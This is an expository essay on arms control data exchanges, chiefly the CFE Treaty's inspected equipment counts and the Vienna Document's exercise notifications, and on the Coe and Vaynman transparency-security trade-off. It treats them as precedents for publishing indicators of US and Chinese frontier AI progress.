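# Arms control data exchanges and SIPRI estimates as precedents for AI indicators

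## Shared military numbers and the question for AI

Since the 1970s, governments that regarded each other as likely enemies have exchanged figures on their tanks, missiles, troops and military budgets. Independent institutes have published their own estimates, often where a government released no figures. Officials in rival governments came to believe some of these numbers and planned around them, but dismissed others.

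The United States and China now have a comparable problem with artificial intelligence, since each wants to know how far the other has got and the available estimates are hard to reconcile. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Epoch AI, an American research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites that finding and adds two months, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American companies often keep their best ones in-house for a while. The 3 percent and seven-month figures could both be right, since they measure different things, but they are little help to an official who has to decide how worried to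 be.

Officials also can't simply rely on what their own side tells them. An OpenAI employee told The Washington Times (2025) that the company had informed senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and confidence gave way to alarm. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Yet almost two years later, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models were still about six months behind. In hindsight, both the complacency and the alarm look overdone. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* attributes part of the difficulty of judging the gap to the fact that neither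 the US nor the Chinese government, nor any company working under either, gains much by disclosing its progress or its constraints.

An AI indicator would be a regularly published figure on a country's frontier AI, such as the number of advanced chips it has or the test scores or training compute of its models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Several organisations already publish figures of this kind, and some researchers want governments to declare them to each other. The military record offers about fifty years of evidence on whether a rival would believe such declarations.

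### Four ways a military figure becomes public

In a data exchange, governments agree to swap figures at set intervals in a fixed format. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required the two governments to exchange data on their missiles, bombers and warheads every six months, and they made some of the totals public. Such an exchange lasts only as long as both governments want it to. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

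The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 as a standing record to which states submit reports and which others can consult. Every year the UN asks member states to report their international transfers of seven categories of major weapons, from battle tanks to missiles. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 states have reported at least once and the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade. The 175 includes any state that reported only once, however long ago. UNODA describes this sort of transparency as a confidence-building measure, a step, usually the sharing of information, intended to reduce fear of attack without limiting weapons.

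To make an independent estimate, a body outside the government concerned uses open sources and a published method. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), for example, estimates China's military spending to be higher than Beijing's official defence budget.

In a unilateral assessment, one government publishes a figure or judgement about another. The US Department of Defense sends Congress an annual report on China's armed forces that includes an estimate of China's nuclear warheads. American intelligence agencies have begun to do something similar for AI. In their threat report of March 2026, they judged that China "is driving AI adoption at scale", as Defense One (2026) reported. This judgement is harder to test because it has no number attached.

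### Five questions to ask of any figure

These routes to publication differ in who does the work and who is blamed for mistakes, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Who supplies the figure? A government reporting on itself knows the answer and may have reasons to shade it. An outside institute has fewer reasons to shade it and knows less.

2. What is the counting rule, the agreed definition that decides what is counted, where and as how much? The choice can move a result by a factor of two without anybody lying. A Chinese research team reckoned that China would spend about one-eighth as much on AI as the United States in 2026 if one counts the capital expenditure of big technology firms, and about one-quarter as much if one counts all domestic AI-related spending ($220 billion against $840 billion), according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than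 figures suggest* (2026).

3. Who can check it? Verification means checking a declared figure by inspection, sensors, records or intelligence. Sometimes a state can do this from home with its national technical means: its own satellites and other remote sensors. The American-Soviet nuclear agreements SALT I and SALT II relied on each side's own intelligence collection, as Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors.

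4. What does the check reveal beyond the figure? An inspector who visits a base to count tanks also sees the state of the tanks, the layout of the base and how the guards behave.

5. What happens when somebody disputes the figure? New START had a joint commission where either side could raise a complaint. A government that objects to a rival's unilateral assessment can issue a denial, and that is usually the end of it.

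### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) argue that the side effects of checking compliance are the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is expensive for both sides of a rivalry, and both would be better off if they negotiated the outcome that arming would have produced and kept the money. Each may fear that the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by allowing its rival to inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so often refuse inspections.

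Coe and Vaynman answer with a model of two states. State B might arm, and state A wants to know whether it is doing so. They bargain over a set of disputed issues in repeated rounds, each of which runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or arming in response. The costly step ends the game.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends in costly conflict.
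3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes known at once.
4. If the investment fails, A may still find out that B tried. The probability of detection, τ, is higher when B is open than when it is closed. A can miss cheating but never gets a false alarm.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either puts up with this or takes the costly step. Both outcomes waste resources. In a deal, A gives B better terms and B refrains from arming. B will refrain only if cheating doesn't pay, which (in slightly simplified notation) requires:

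δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k

On the left, S is the value that the deal saves compared with its collapse, so it is the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying. The term in brackets is the chance that B loses this reward, either because its arms programme succeeds and becomes visible or because it fails and A detects it. On the right, G is B's gain from being newly armed, relative to what it would get after A punished it. The discount factor δ is below one because both states value later payoffs less.

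For a given temptation, this inequality sets a minimum for τ, which measures how well A can detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If A's satellites and spies already meet it, the two sides can make a "closed deal" without inspectors. Otherwise, B has to become more transparent.

Opening up B raises τ, but A may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. A could use what it has learned to attack or arm while B is exposed, and B could expel the monitors and arm openly. The deal holds only if it can give each side at least as much as that side would get by leaving it. Since A gains more from leaving as it learns more, there is a ceiling on how open B can safely be, which is the security requirement. An open deal exists if the floor on openness is no higher than this ceiling. When the useful secrets are located right next to what A needs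 to see, the floor can be above the ceiling, and then no level of inspection works for both sides.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, state A would see cheating as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Mistrust alone therefore cannot explain why states arm. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

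The negotiations between the world wars are the most useful case for studying numbers, because the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without providing for inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their construction. The British Admiralty wrote of the number of ships and the size of their guns that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters".

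Armies and air forces were harder to count. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country a large pool of trained men outside its standing army. Counting these forces reliably would have required inspectors on the ground. The Allies knew inspections could work because they had carried them out in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to accept them at home, mainly to hide shortages rather than an illegal build-up. Some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the Admiralty considered tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise, under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, to help defend it against Germany.

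Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety. Besides the interwar talks, they cover Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990 and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off in their theory arises in important places, but not how much of each failure it caused. There are also two serious rival explanations.

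One alternative to the espionage explanation is that governments may not want a deal in the first place. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that in present-day nuclear talks, the technical problem of sharing proof without inviting espionage matters only once both sides are open in principle to an agreement. Another alternative is domestic politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), no technical expert had derived either number, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks. Coe and Vaynman reply to arguments of this type that domestic opponents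 have so many grounds for objection only because governments won't accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. The 1963 talks seem to fit both accounts. The risk of espionage explains why the two sides had to bargain over inspections, but it can't explain why they got stuck at three and seven.

The model is also difficult to apply to data exchanges because it concerns agreements that limit arms, and many exchanges limit nothing. A state has less to gain from misreporting when no cap depends on the report, so rivals can probably accept weaker checks. Disclosure is still dangerous, though, because a number reveals just as much whether or not a treaty caps it. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will publish whatever it can credibly reveal to its own advantage, with or without an agreement. If that is right, the figures worth negotiating over are mostly the ones a government would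 rather keep secret.

AI is an awkward case on this account. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how the mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation, and Daley borrows two of their examples. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places the data centres that train frontier models somewhere between the two. Outsiders can find a cluster of thousands of advanced chips because it draws a lot of power and needs cooling, which is why he considers it defensible to monitor training compute in the near term. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed size, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they have been. From the answers, the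 monitor could also work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Figures that look harmless when they are exchanged may become harmful later, since the recipient can keep them and analyse them again with better AI.

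## The CFE Treaty: counts of weapons checked by inspectors

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited the non-nuclear weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Each had to tell the others how many tanks, artillery pieces and aircraft it had and which units held them, and let foreign officers inspect them. The two alliances had earlier negotiated for almost sixteen years without agreeing on a seemingly much simpler count, the number of Warsaw Pact troops in central Europe.

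### The troop count that blocked a treaty

In 1973, NATO and Warsaw Pact states opened talks in Vienna on reducing their armies in Central Europe, known as the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks. They covered the two Germanies, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Benelux countries. According to NTI, an American non-profit that tracks arms control treaties, the two sides reached a preliminary agreement to limit their forces to 700,000 ground troops and 200,000 air force troops each.

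The two sides never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. In 1976 the Pact put its ground troops in the area at about 805,000, while NATO's estimate was around 960,000. To reach the ceiling of about 700,000, the Pact would have had to withdraw roughly 105,000 soldiers by its own figures and 260,000 by NATO's. After the smaller cut, NATO would still have counted some 855,000 troops and concluded that the Pact was cheating from the first day. The Pact could not have made the larger cut without admitting that its official figures were false.

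Part of the gap may have come from different definitions of a soldier, since Eastern armies gave men in uniform some jobs that civilians did in the West. Without an agreed definition or access to each other's barracks, neither side could show how much of the gap this explained. The talks closed in February 1989 without a treaty.

The CFE negotiations began in Vienna a month later and concentrated on weapons. They could easily have run into the same trouble, because around the turn of 1989 both alliances had published figures for their forces that were far apart in some categories. In *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, Koulik and Kokoski (1991) attribute most of the difference to counting rules. Both worked at SIPRI, and Koulik was a Soviet researcher. NATO had counted artillery with a calibre of 100 millimetres or more, for example, whereas the Warsaw Pact had included guns from 75 millimetres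 and mortars from 50. By the end of 1989 officials were privately acknowledging that the two sets of figures did not differ much after adjusting for the counting rules.

The negotiators agreed on definitions before they relied on any totals. In April 1990 they tested this approach by informally exchanging figures on artillery, the only class of weapon they had defined by then. No government is known to have complained that another's figures conflicted with its own information.

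Troops were never regulated in the same way as weapons. A companion agreement of 1992 set ceilings on military personnel, but each state chose its own. Russia's ceiling was 1,450,000, and by November 1995 it was declaring 818,471 personnel.

### What counts as a tank

The treaty capped five classes of weapon, known as treaty-limited equipment. The official British edition of the text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), gives the definitions and the limits for each alliance. A separate protocol lists the existing models in each class, and Koulik and Kokoski counted them.

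| Class | Definition, in brief | Limit per alliance | Models listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Tracked, at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a gun of at least 75 mm that turns through 360 degrees | 20,000 | 24 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured infantry carriers, and lighter vehicles with a gun of at least 75 mm | 30,000 | 80 |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | 20,000 | About 100 |
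| Combat aircraft | Aeroplanes armed and equipped to attack targets, and other versions of the same models, but not primary trainers | 6,800 | 55 |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters equipped to fire guided weapons, with an integrated aiming system | 2,000 | 17 |

The negotiators wrote these definitions for inspectors who would measure vehicles on site. Unladen weight, for instance, leaves out fuel, ammunition, the crew and any armour that can be unbolted. The cut-off for artillery had as much to do with inspection as with firepower. William Megill, a Canadian colonel who advised his country's delegation, explained, "We couldn't go all over the place looking for every 81mm piece." The excluded mortars were lethal, but there were too many of them and they were too small to find.

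The list of models removed much of the remaining room for argument. An inspector who found a T-72 did not have to weigh it, because it was listed as a tank. States also had to supply photographs of each model and update the list as new models entered service.

The MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet tracked carrier, still caused trouble because it could tow a gun or carry infantry, and only the infantry version counted towards the limits. A Soviet diplomat maintained that 12,800 of them were harmless "look-alikes" used for towing artillery and as ambulances. To turn the infantry version into a look-alike, the treaty required removing the seats on the left-hand side and welding the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points, so that a squad would no longer fit. Inspectors could look inside and check the welds.

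The counting rules exempted weapons that were still in the factory, in a museum, used only for research, or passing through the area for seven days or less. Weapons awaiting export or disposal were also exempt, within limits, as were some vehicles of internal security forces. States could have used these exceptions to hide weapons, so the treaty required them to report several of the exempt categories separately. If the numbers stayed unusually high for more than two years in a row, other states could demand an explanation.

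### From national totals down to the barracks

Each state submitted its data on six standard charts. A history of the treaty's implementation on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describes what went into them:

- Chart I set out the chain of command and gave every unit a permanent reference number.
- Chart II gave national totals by model, broken down by geographical zone for ground weapons.
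- Chart III gave the holdings of each unit and storage site. It also covered some equipment that the treaty did not cap, such as transport helicopters.
- Chart IV covered weapons in the area that did not belong to the regular armed forces, including those of internal security troops.
- Chart V listed the places open to inspection and what each of them held.
- Chart VI listed the airports, harbours and border crossings through which inspectors could enter.

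Locations came with map coordinates. Each tank was counted in the national total, in its regiment's holdings and in its base's holdings, so a government that wanted to hide a few hundred tanks had to make all three agree. Armies also equip similar units to a standard pattern, so analysts who knew what a Soviet tank regiment normally had could spot a regiment whose declared holdings were too low. Koulik and Kokoski note that people sometimes called this combination of unit, location and equipment "battle intelligence". Before 1990, governments had employed large numbers of intelligence officers to piece it together.

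States first exchanged data on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. They then had 90 days to send corrections, and the corrected figures of February 1991 became the official starting point. After the treaty came into force, each state sent a full update every 15 December showing its forces as of the following 1 January. Between updates, it had to report within five days if a unit's holdings in any class changed by 10 percent or more, and announce permanent changes to its force structure 42 days ahead.

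These figures determined how much each state had to destroy. In February 1991 the Soviet Union declared 20,725 tanks in the treaty area. Its share of the Warsaw Pact's limit was 13,150, so it had to get rid of 7,575. Each tank it left undeclared would have reduced the number it had to destroy by one, unless someone found it later.

### How many inspections a state had to accept

The unit of inspection was the "object of verification". This was usually a regiment, brigade, air wing or independent battalion that held treaty-limited equipment, but storage sites, repair units, training establishments and military airfields could also qualify. A "declared site" was the place where one or more objects were located. In Germany, for example, the American 36th Fighter Wing was one object at one site, Bitburg Air Base. Three American battalions at Warner Barracks in Bamberg were three objects at a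 single site.

Each state had a passive inspection quota, the number of inspections it had to accept in a given period. This was a percentage of its objects of verification, not counting the sites where it was destroying weapons. In February 1991 the Soviet Union declared 910 objects. Had it survived and kept that number, its obligations would have looked like this, rounded down:

| Period | Quota | Inspections the Soviet Union had to accept |
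|---|---|---|
| First 120 days, to check the starting figures | 20% of objects | 182 |
| Each of the next three years, during the reductions | 10% | 91 |
| The following 120 days, to check the new figures | 20% | 182 |
| Every year after that | 15% | 136 |

No single country could carry out more than half of these inspections in a calendar year. Some could be challenge inspections of places that were not on any list. In the first 120 days, challenge inspections could make up at most 15 percent of the total, or 27 for the Soviet Union. The inspectors would pick an area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse a challenge inspection but not an inspection of a declared site. Inspections to watch weapons being destroyed had no quota.

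For an ordinary inspection, a team of up to nine gave at least 36 hours' notice. The notice named the airport or border crossing where the team would arrive, but the team disclosed which base it intended to visit only after arrival. The entry point did not necessarily narrow down the possible sites much. Greece, for example, had approved both of its entry points, Athens airport and the port of Piraeus, for 47 of its declared sites. The inspectors could spend up to 48 hours at a site.

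Suppose that inspectors visit a random 20 percent of a state's declared objects and always recognise a surplus when they see it. Each object then has an 80 percent chance of not being visited. If the state hides surplus tanks at ten objects, the chance that inspectors miss all ten is about 0.8 to the power of ten, or 11 percent. If it hides them at only two, inspectors would miss both 64 percent of the time.

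This was probably good enough for the treaty's purpose of preventing a surprise attack. Koulik and Kokoski quote one account of Western expert opinion that put the threshold for a militarily significant violation at 20 to 30 percent above the limits. For Soviet tanks, that would mean at least 2,600 extra vehicles, far too many to fit in two barracks. Inspectors could also use satellite pictures to decide where to look, instead of choosing sites at random. Equipment at undeclared sites was harder to detect, because only satellites and the small number of challenge inspections would help.

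The negotiators had argued at length over how to set the inspection quotas. NATO wanted to base them on a country's area and the number of weapons it held. By independent estimates, that would have meant about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. The Warsaw Pact wanted to count military units and installations, and the final formula was closer to its position. The formula's obvious weakness was that a state could reduce the number of inspections by declaring fewer objects.

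Inspectors inevitably learned more than the number of tanks. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, this is the main danger of inspections, and the treaty gave governments some protection against it. The host could designate a building or piece of equipment as a "sensitive point" and restrict access to it. Governments could also remove anyone from another state's list of inspectors without giving a reason. But Jonathan Dean, a former American negotiator at the MBFR talks, thought the extra information was one of the treaty's benefits. He expected inspections to help both sides judge the readiness, training, morale and leadership of the other's forces. By 1990 the two alliances had formally declared that they were no longer adversaries, which presumably made his view easier to accept.

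### The arguments over the Soviet figures

In November 1990 the Soviet Union declared fewer weapons than NATO had expected. Some Western officials suspected it of deliberately understating its holdings. Others thought that Soviet commanders had planned to ship equipment out of the treaty area before the signing, missed the deadline and reported the planned numbers anyway.

Some of the error was on the Western side. The American estimate rested on surveillance from before the signing, when equipment was still leaving, and the United States later revised it downwards, which closed much of the gap. Germany and several other European states had to correct what one American official called "gross mistakes" in their declarations. The United States' figures for its own equipment implied that it had kept more than 6,800 tanks in Europe before it began sending some to the Persian Gulf, around 1,000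 more than outsiders had thought.

The number of Soviet objects of verification was harder to explain. NATO had expected about 1,600 and the Soviet Union declared 895. Inspections in the opening period were set at 20 percent of the declared objects, so the lower count meant 179 inspections instead of 320. The dispute went to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing committee of all the parties that met privately in Vienna. Soviet officials explained that 120 regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe had already lost their equipment, as Western negotiators had accepted before the signing. They attributed another 80 missing sites to the withdrawals from Eastern Europe. They also seem to have removed all treaty-limited equipment from chemical and communications units, which eliminated a further 360 objects. Together these changes account for 560 of the roughly 700 missing objects. Soviet officials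 attributed the rest to mergers of under-strength units and to training areas that had dropped below the reporting threshold. The corrections of February 1991 raised the total only to 910.

In the months before the signing, the Soviet Union moved a much larger quantity of equipment, including about 17,000 tanks, out of the treaty area to places east of the Urals. This broke no rule, because there was no treaty yet and the limits would apply only west of the mountains. But it meant that the Warsaw Pact would destroy only about half of the 100,000 weapons that Western governments had expected. The move was not much of a secret. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wrote to his American counterpart about what would happen to the withdrawn tanks, and much of the equipment stood in the open in Siberia, where it could be counted from satellite images.

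The dispute that held up ratification was about units that the Soviet Union had reassigned without moving them. It had transferred three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence troops. Altogether it reassigned 5,457 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces to coastal defence, naval infantry, civil defence and the rocket forces that operated its long-range missiles. It then argued that none of these counted, because the negotiations had covered only ground, air and air defence forces. NATO replied that any tank on land in the treaty area counted, whoever owned it.

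Both sides agreed on the facts here. The deputy chief of the Soviet general staff confirmed the transfer of the divisions in a newspaper, and said that the process had begun in 1987. What they needed was a ruling on whether the equipment counted, and in practice they had to negotiate one. Ratification stalled until the two foreign ministers, James Baker and Alexander Bessmertnykh, reached a deal in Lisbon on 1 June 1991. Two weeks later, the Soviet government made a legally binding statement to the other parties, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed with the treaty. It promised to:

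- cut an additional 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, equal to what coastal defence and naval infantry had held at signature;
- open the equipment of those forces to challenge inspections;
- give the rocket forces no more than 1,701 armoured personnel carriers and no other treaty-limited weapons;
- accept that any other treaty-limited equipment based on land in the area would count, whichever service it belonged to, unless the treaty or its associated declarations made an exception.

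On the same day, the Soviet Union made a separate political promise to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles east of the Urals. No inspectors would watch, so it agreed to leave enough visible evidence to show any destruction it carried out there under the naval settlement. This meant other states would have to check by satellite. Five years later, at the treaty's first review conference, Russia had still not fulfilled this weaker promise and pledged to do so by 2000.

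American satellites provided most of the evidence because inspections had not yet started. Koulik and Kokoski describe these methods as very capable but far from infallible, and the inflated American estimate supports their view.

### Joint inspections and a shared database

The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty came into force. In May 1992 its successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves, and the parties began to apply the treaty provisionally that July. In the first 120 days, American teams carried out 43 inspections of declared sites and only one challenge inspection. The treaty formally entered into force on 9 November 1992.

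The hostile alliance that NATO had expected to inspect no longer existed, and NATO soon began to share inspections with its former members. In January 1993 it invited the Eastern states to add officers to its inspection teams. NATO led 83 multinational teams on inspections in Eastern Europe between then and June 1994. A German general recalled that the hosts did not at first understand why officers from other former Warsaw Pact countries were coming along. In 1994 Western officers began to join teams that Eastern states sent to inspect one another.

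NATO's verification staff in Brussels kept a database called VERITY, which held the NATO countries' annual force figures, the findings of their inspection reports and data from their visits to watch weapons being destroyed. In November 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists, NATO offered access to all 14 Eastern parties. All except Armenia and Azerbaijan accepted and sent staff for training, and the expanded system started up in March 1994 with 28 of the treaty's 30 members. Agencies used it to follow the annual exchanges and notices of destruction, and to look up who had inspected what and when. By mid-1994 it also contained inspection reports from all but two of the new republics.

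VERITY had no legal status and its use was voluntary, but it probably mattered a good deal to the smaller states. In 1991 only the United States and the Soviet Union had their own spy satellites, so a country like Hungary could do little to check Russian or Romanian figures beyond the few inspections it could afford. With VERITY, it could read what other countries' inspectors had found. No complete list of inspections exists for the first two years, because Eastern states did not systematically log theirs in a central record before June 1994.

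### What the treaty achieved, and how it collapsed

By the end of the reduction period in November 1995, both groups of states had gone below their ceilings.

| | Declared, July 1992 | Ceiling | Declared, November 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western group | 84,566 | 75,912 | 57,194 |
| Eastern group | 110,581 | 78,800 | 73,619 |

The figures cover all five classes together. The Western ceiling is the total that NATO members had allotted themselves, which was slightly below the treaty's limit. By the review conference of May 1996, the parties had reduced their holdings by more than 58,000 items and carried out over 2,500 inspections. The totals in a later count were more than 72,000 items and 5,500 inspections.

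The Federation of American Scientists history attributes much of the decline to causes other than the treaty. American holdings in Europe fell from 12,846 to 4,718, mostly because the army had sent equipment to the Gulf War and then shrank after the Cold War. Russia's fell from 42,692 to 25,356 at a time when it was short of money. Most states would quite possibly have cut about as deeply without the treaty, but their neighbours would not have had a set of figures for following the cuts. Even in these favourable years, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus all missed the deadline for finishing their reductions.

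The limits became outdated because they balanced one alliance against another, and one of the alliances had dissolved. Russia also objected to the special limits on the northern and southern flanks of the treaty area, which restricted how much it could station in parts of its own territory. The parties loosened the flank limits in 1996. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance limits with ceilings for individual countries, but it could enter into force only if all 30 parties ratified it. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Moldova and Georgia, as it had promised to do when the adapted treaty was signed. Russia replied that this promise was a political commitment unrelated to ratification.

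On 14 July 2007, Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty. It stopped sending data and receiving inspectors when the suspension took effect that December. NATO members kept complying for another four years, apparently in the hope that Russia would come back. In November 2011 the United States and its allies, along with Georgia and Moldova, stopped carrying out some of their obligations towards Russia but continued to apply the treaty among themselves. Russia stayed in the Joint Consultative Group, the committee for settling disputes about the data, until March 2015.

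Russia began its formal withdrawal in May 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, and the withdrawal took effect that November. NATO members responded by suspending their own participation, on 7 December 2023 according to NTI. NTI's record of the treaty, which it stopped updating in April 2026, lists no return by either side. The treaty has no end date and nobody has abolished it, but Russia and NATO no longer exchange data under it. Since 2007, the main agreed source of detailed Russian figures has been the Vienna Document, a separate European exchange that does not limit forces.

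Governments trusted the CFE figures largely because states divided their national totals into units that foreign inspectors could visit at short notice, and because the larger powers could check the declarations against their own satellite images. The serious doubts concerned weapons that a state had moved across a boundary or assigned to a different service, because an accurate declaration of these could still mislead. Russia left the treaty because of disputes over its limits and over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, despite the quality of the data.

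## The Vienna Document: annual exchanges without limits on forces

The Vienna Document is an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States, Canada and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. It dates from 1990 and was last fully revised in 2011. Each state reports on its armed forces once a year, announces its larger exercises and accepts a few foreign inspectors, but the agreement does not limit how many soldiers or tanks a state can have.

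During the Cold War both alliances regularly held large military exercises, and an army on exercise looks much like one about to attack. According to the OSCE, governments wanted early warning in case a rival used manoeuvres as cover for a surprise offensive. At Helsinki in 1975 they agreed to announce exercises of about 25,000 troops or more, and later agreements lowered this threshold.

The commitments are "politically binding". Governments promise each other to carry them out, but they sign and ratify no treaty, so breaking the promise is not in itself a breach of international law. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Major instruments of European conventional arms control* points out that compliance therefore depends largely on each state's goodwill and on pressure from the others. A practical advantage is that the states can revise the document without waiting for 57 parliaments to ratify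 the changes, the stage at which the adapted CFE Treaty stalled. But every revision needs the consent of all participants, including those it is aimed at.

### What states have to report

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011) requires each state to send the others data on its forces by 15 December, valid from 1 January. The data cover forces in Europe, including Russia west of the Urals, and in Central Asia. Each state lists its army and air units down to brigade or regiment level and gives each unit's headquarters location, authorised peacetime strength and major weapons. It also reports its defence policy, its military budget and its plans for deploying major weapons. Nonproliferation eLearning lists missile systems, naval forces and uncrewed vehicles among the gaps in the document's coverage.

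For exercises, the duties depend on size. Reaching any one of these numbers is enough to trigger them:

| Forces taking part | Notice 42 days ahead | Foreign observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery of at least 100 mm | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a landing from the sea, by helicopter or by parachute | 3,000 | 3,500 |

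According to War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, the host of an exercise must brief observers on the scenario, let them talk to individual soldiers and fly them over the exercise area. The document also limits each state to one exercise with more than 40,000 troops in any three calendar years.

States can check on each other through two types of visit, inspections and evaluation visits. Inspectors can spend up to 48 hours in an area where they suspect an unannounced exercise, but no state has to accept more than three inspections a year. In an evaluation visit, foreign officers go to a single unit and compare it with the annual figures. Each year, a state must accept one evaluation visit for every 60 units it has reported, rounded up, with a maximum of 15 visits.

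Even the largest army in Europe therefore receives at most 18 of these visits a year, compared with the 136 that the CFE Treaty's long-term quota implied for the Soviet Union. All foreign governments share the limit of three inspections, so early requests can use it up by spring.

### How to keep an exercise below the threshold

The thresholds apply to troops taking part in the same exercise under a single operational command. The government that holds the exercise decides, at least initially, what that covers. Suppose that it wants to train 40,000 troops with 800 tanks, and that its other weapons stay below the thresholds in each part of a divided exercise. It has several options:

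| How the government presents the exercise | Advance notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| One exercise | 42 days | Yes |
| Four exercises, each with 10,000 troops and 200 tanks | 42 days | No |
| Five exercises, each with 8,000 troops and 160 tanks | None | No |
| One exercise sprung on the troops, over within 72 hours | None; notice when it starts | No |

The last row falls under an exception for exercises that a government calls without warning its own soldiers. The exception makes some sense because an army can't test whether its units are ready to move at short notice if it announces the test six weeks earlier. But it also means that other countries get the least notice of the exercises that most resemble the start of an attack.

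Western analysts accuse Russia of using most of these methods. According to *Zapad-2017* (2017), published by the British defence institute RUSI, Russia presented parts of one large exercise, Osen, as three separate ones in 2009. The *ZAPAD 2017 Quick Guide* reports that Russia left out naval, air, logistics and railway troops for Zapad-2013, an exercise in western Russia and Belarus. The Vienna Document counts support troops, so it is hard to see how Russia could have justified omitting the logistics units.

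The next Zapad exercise, in September 2017, is the best example because so many people tried to count it. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required observers. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks the total down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 Russians at home. The announced equipment included 250 tanks and 200 rocket and artillery systems, according to NATO (2017). That was enough tanks to require notification but fewer than the 300 that would have required observers, and the artillery was below the thresholds for both.

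Western estimates ran as high as 100,000 troops, a figure the German defence minister repeated in public. Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* considers that massively exaggerated but also calls Russia's claim to have stayed below 13,000 certainly false. The National Interest's *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017* explains most of the difference between these figures. The official figure was probably true of the exercises Russia had labelled as Zapad. Including the linked exercises brings the total close to the 40,000 that the American general Ben Hodges had claimed. Including every exercise that Russia and Belarus officially reported in those weeks, and counting troops again each time they took part, gives nearly 150,000.

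If this is right, Russia defined the exercise to suit itself and did not need to hide any soldiers. The Soviet Union had done something similar when it kept three divisions out of the CFE count by transferring them to the navy. In that case, the other governments could withhold ratification until they got a ruling, whereas in 2017 they could only complain.

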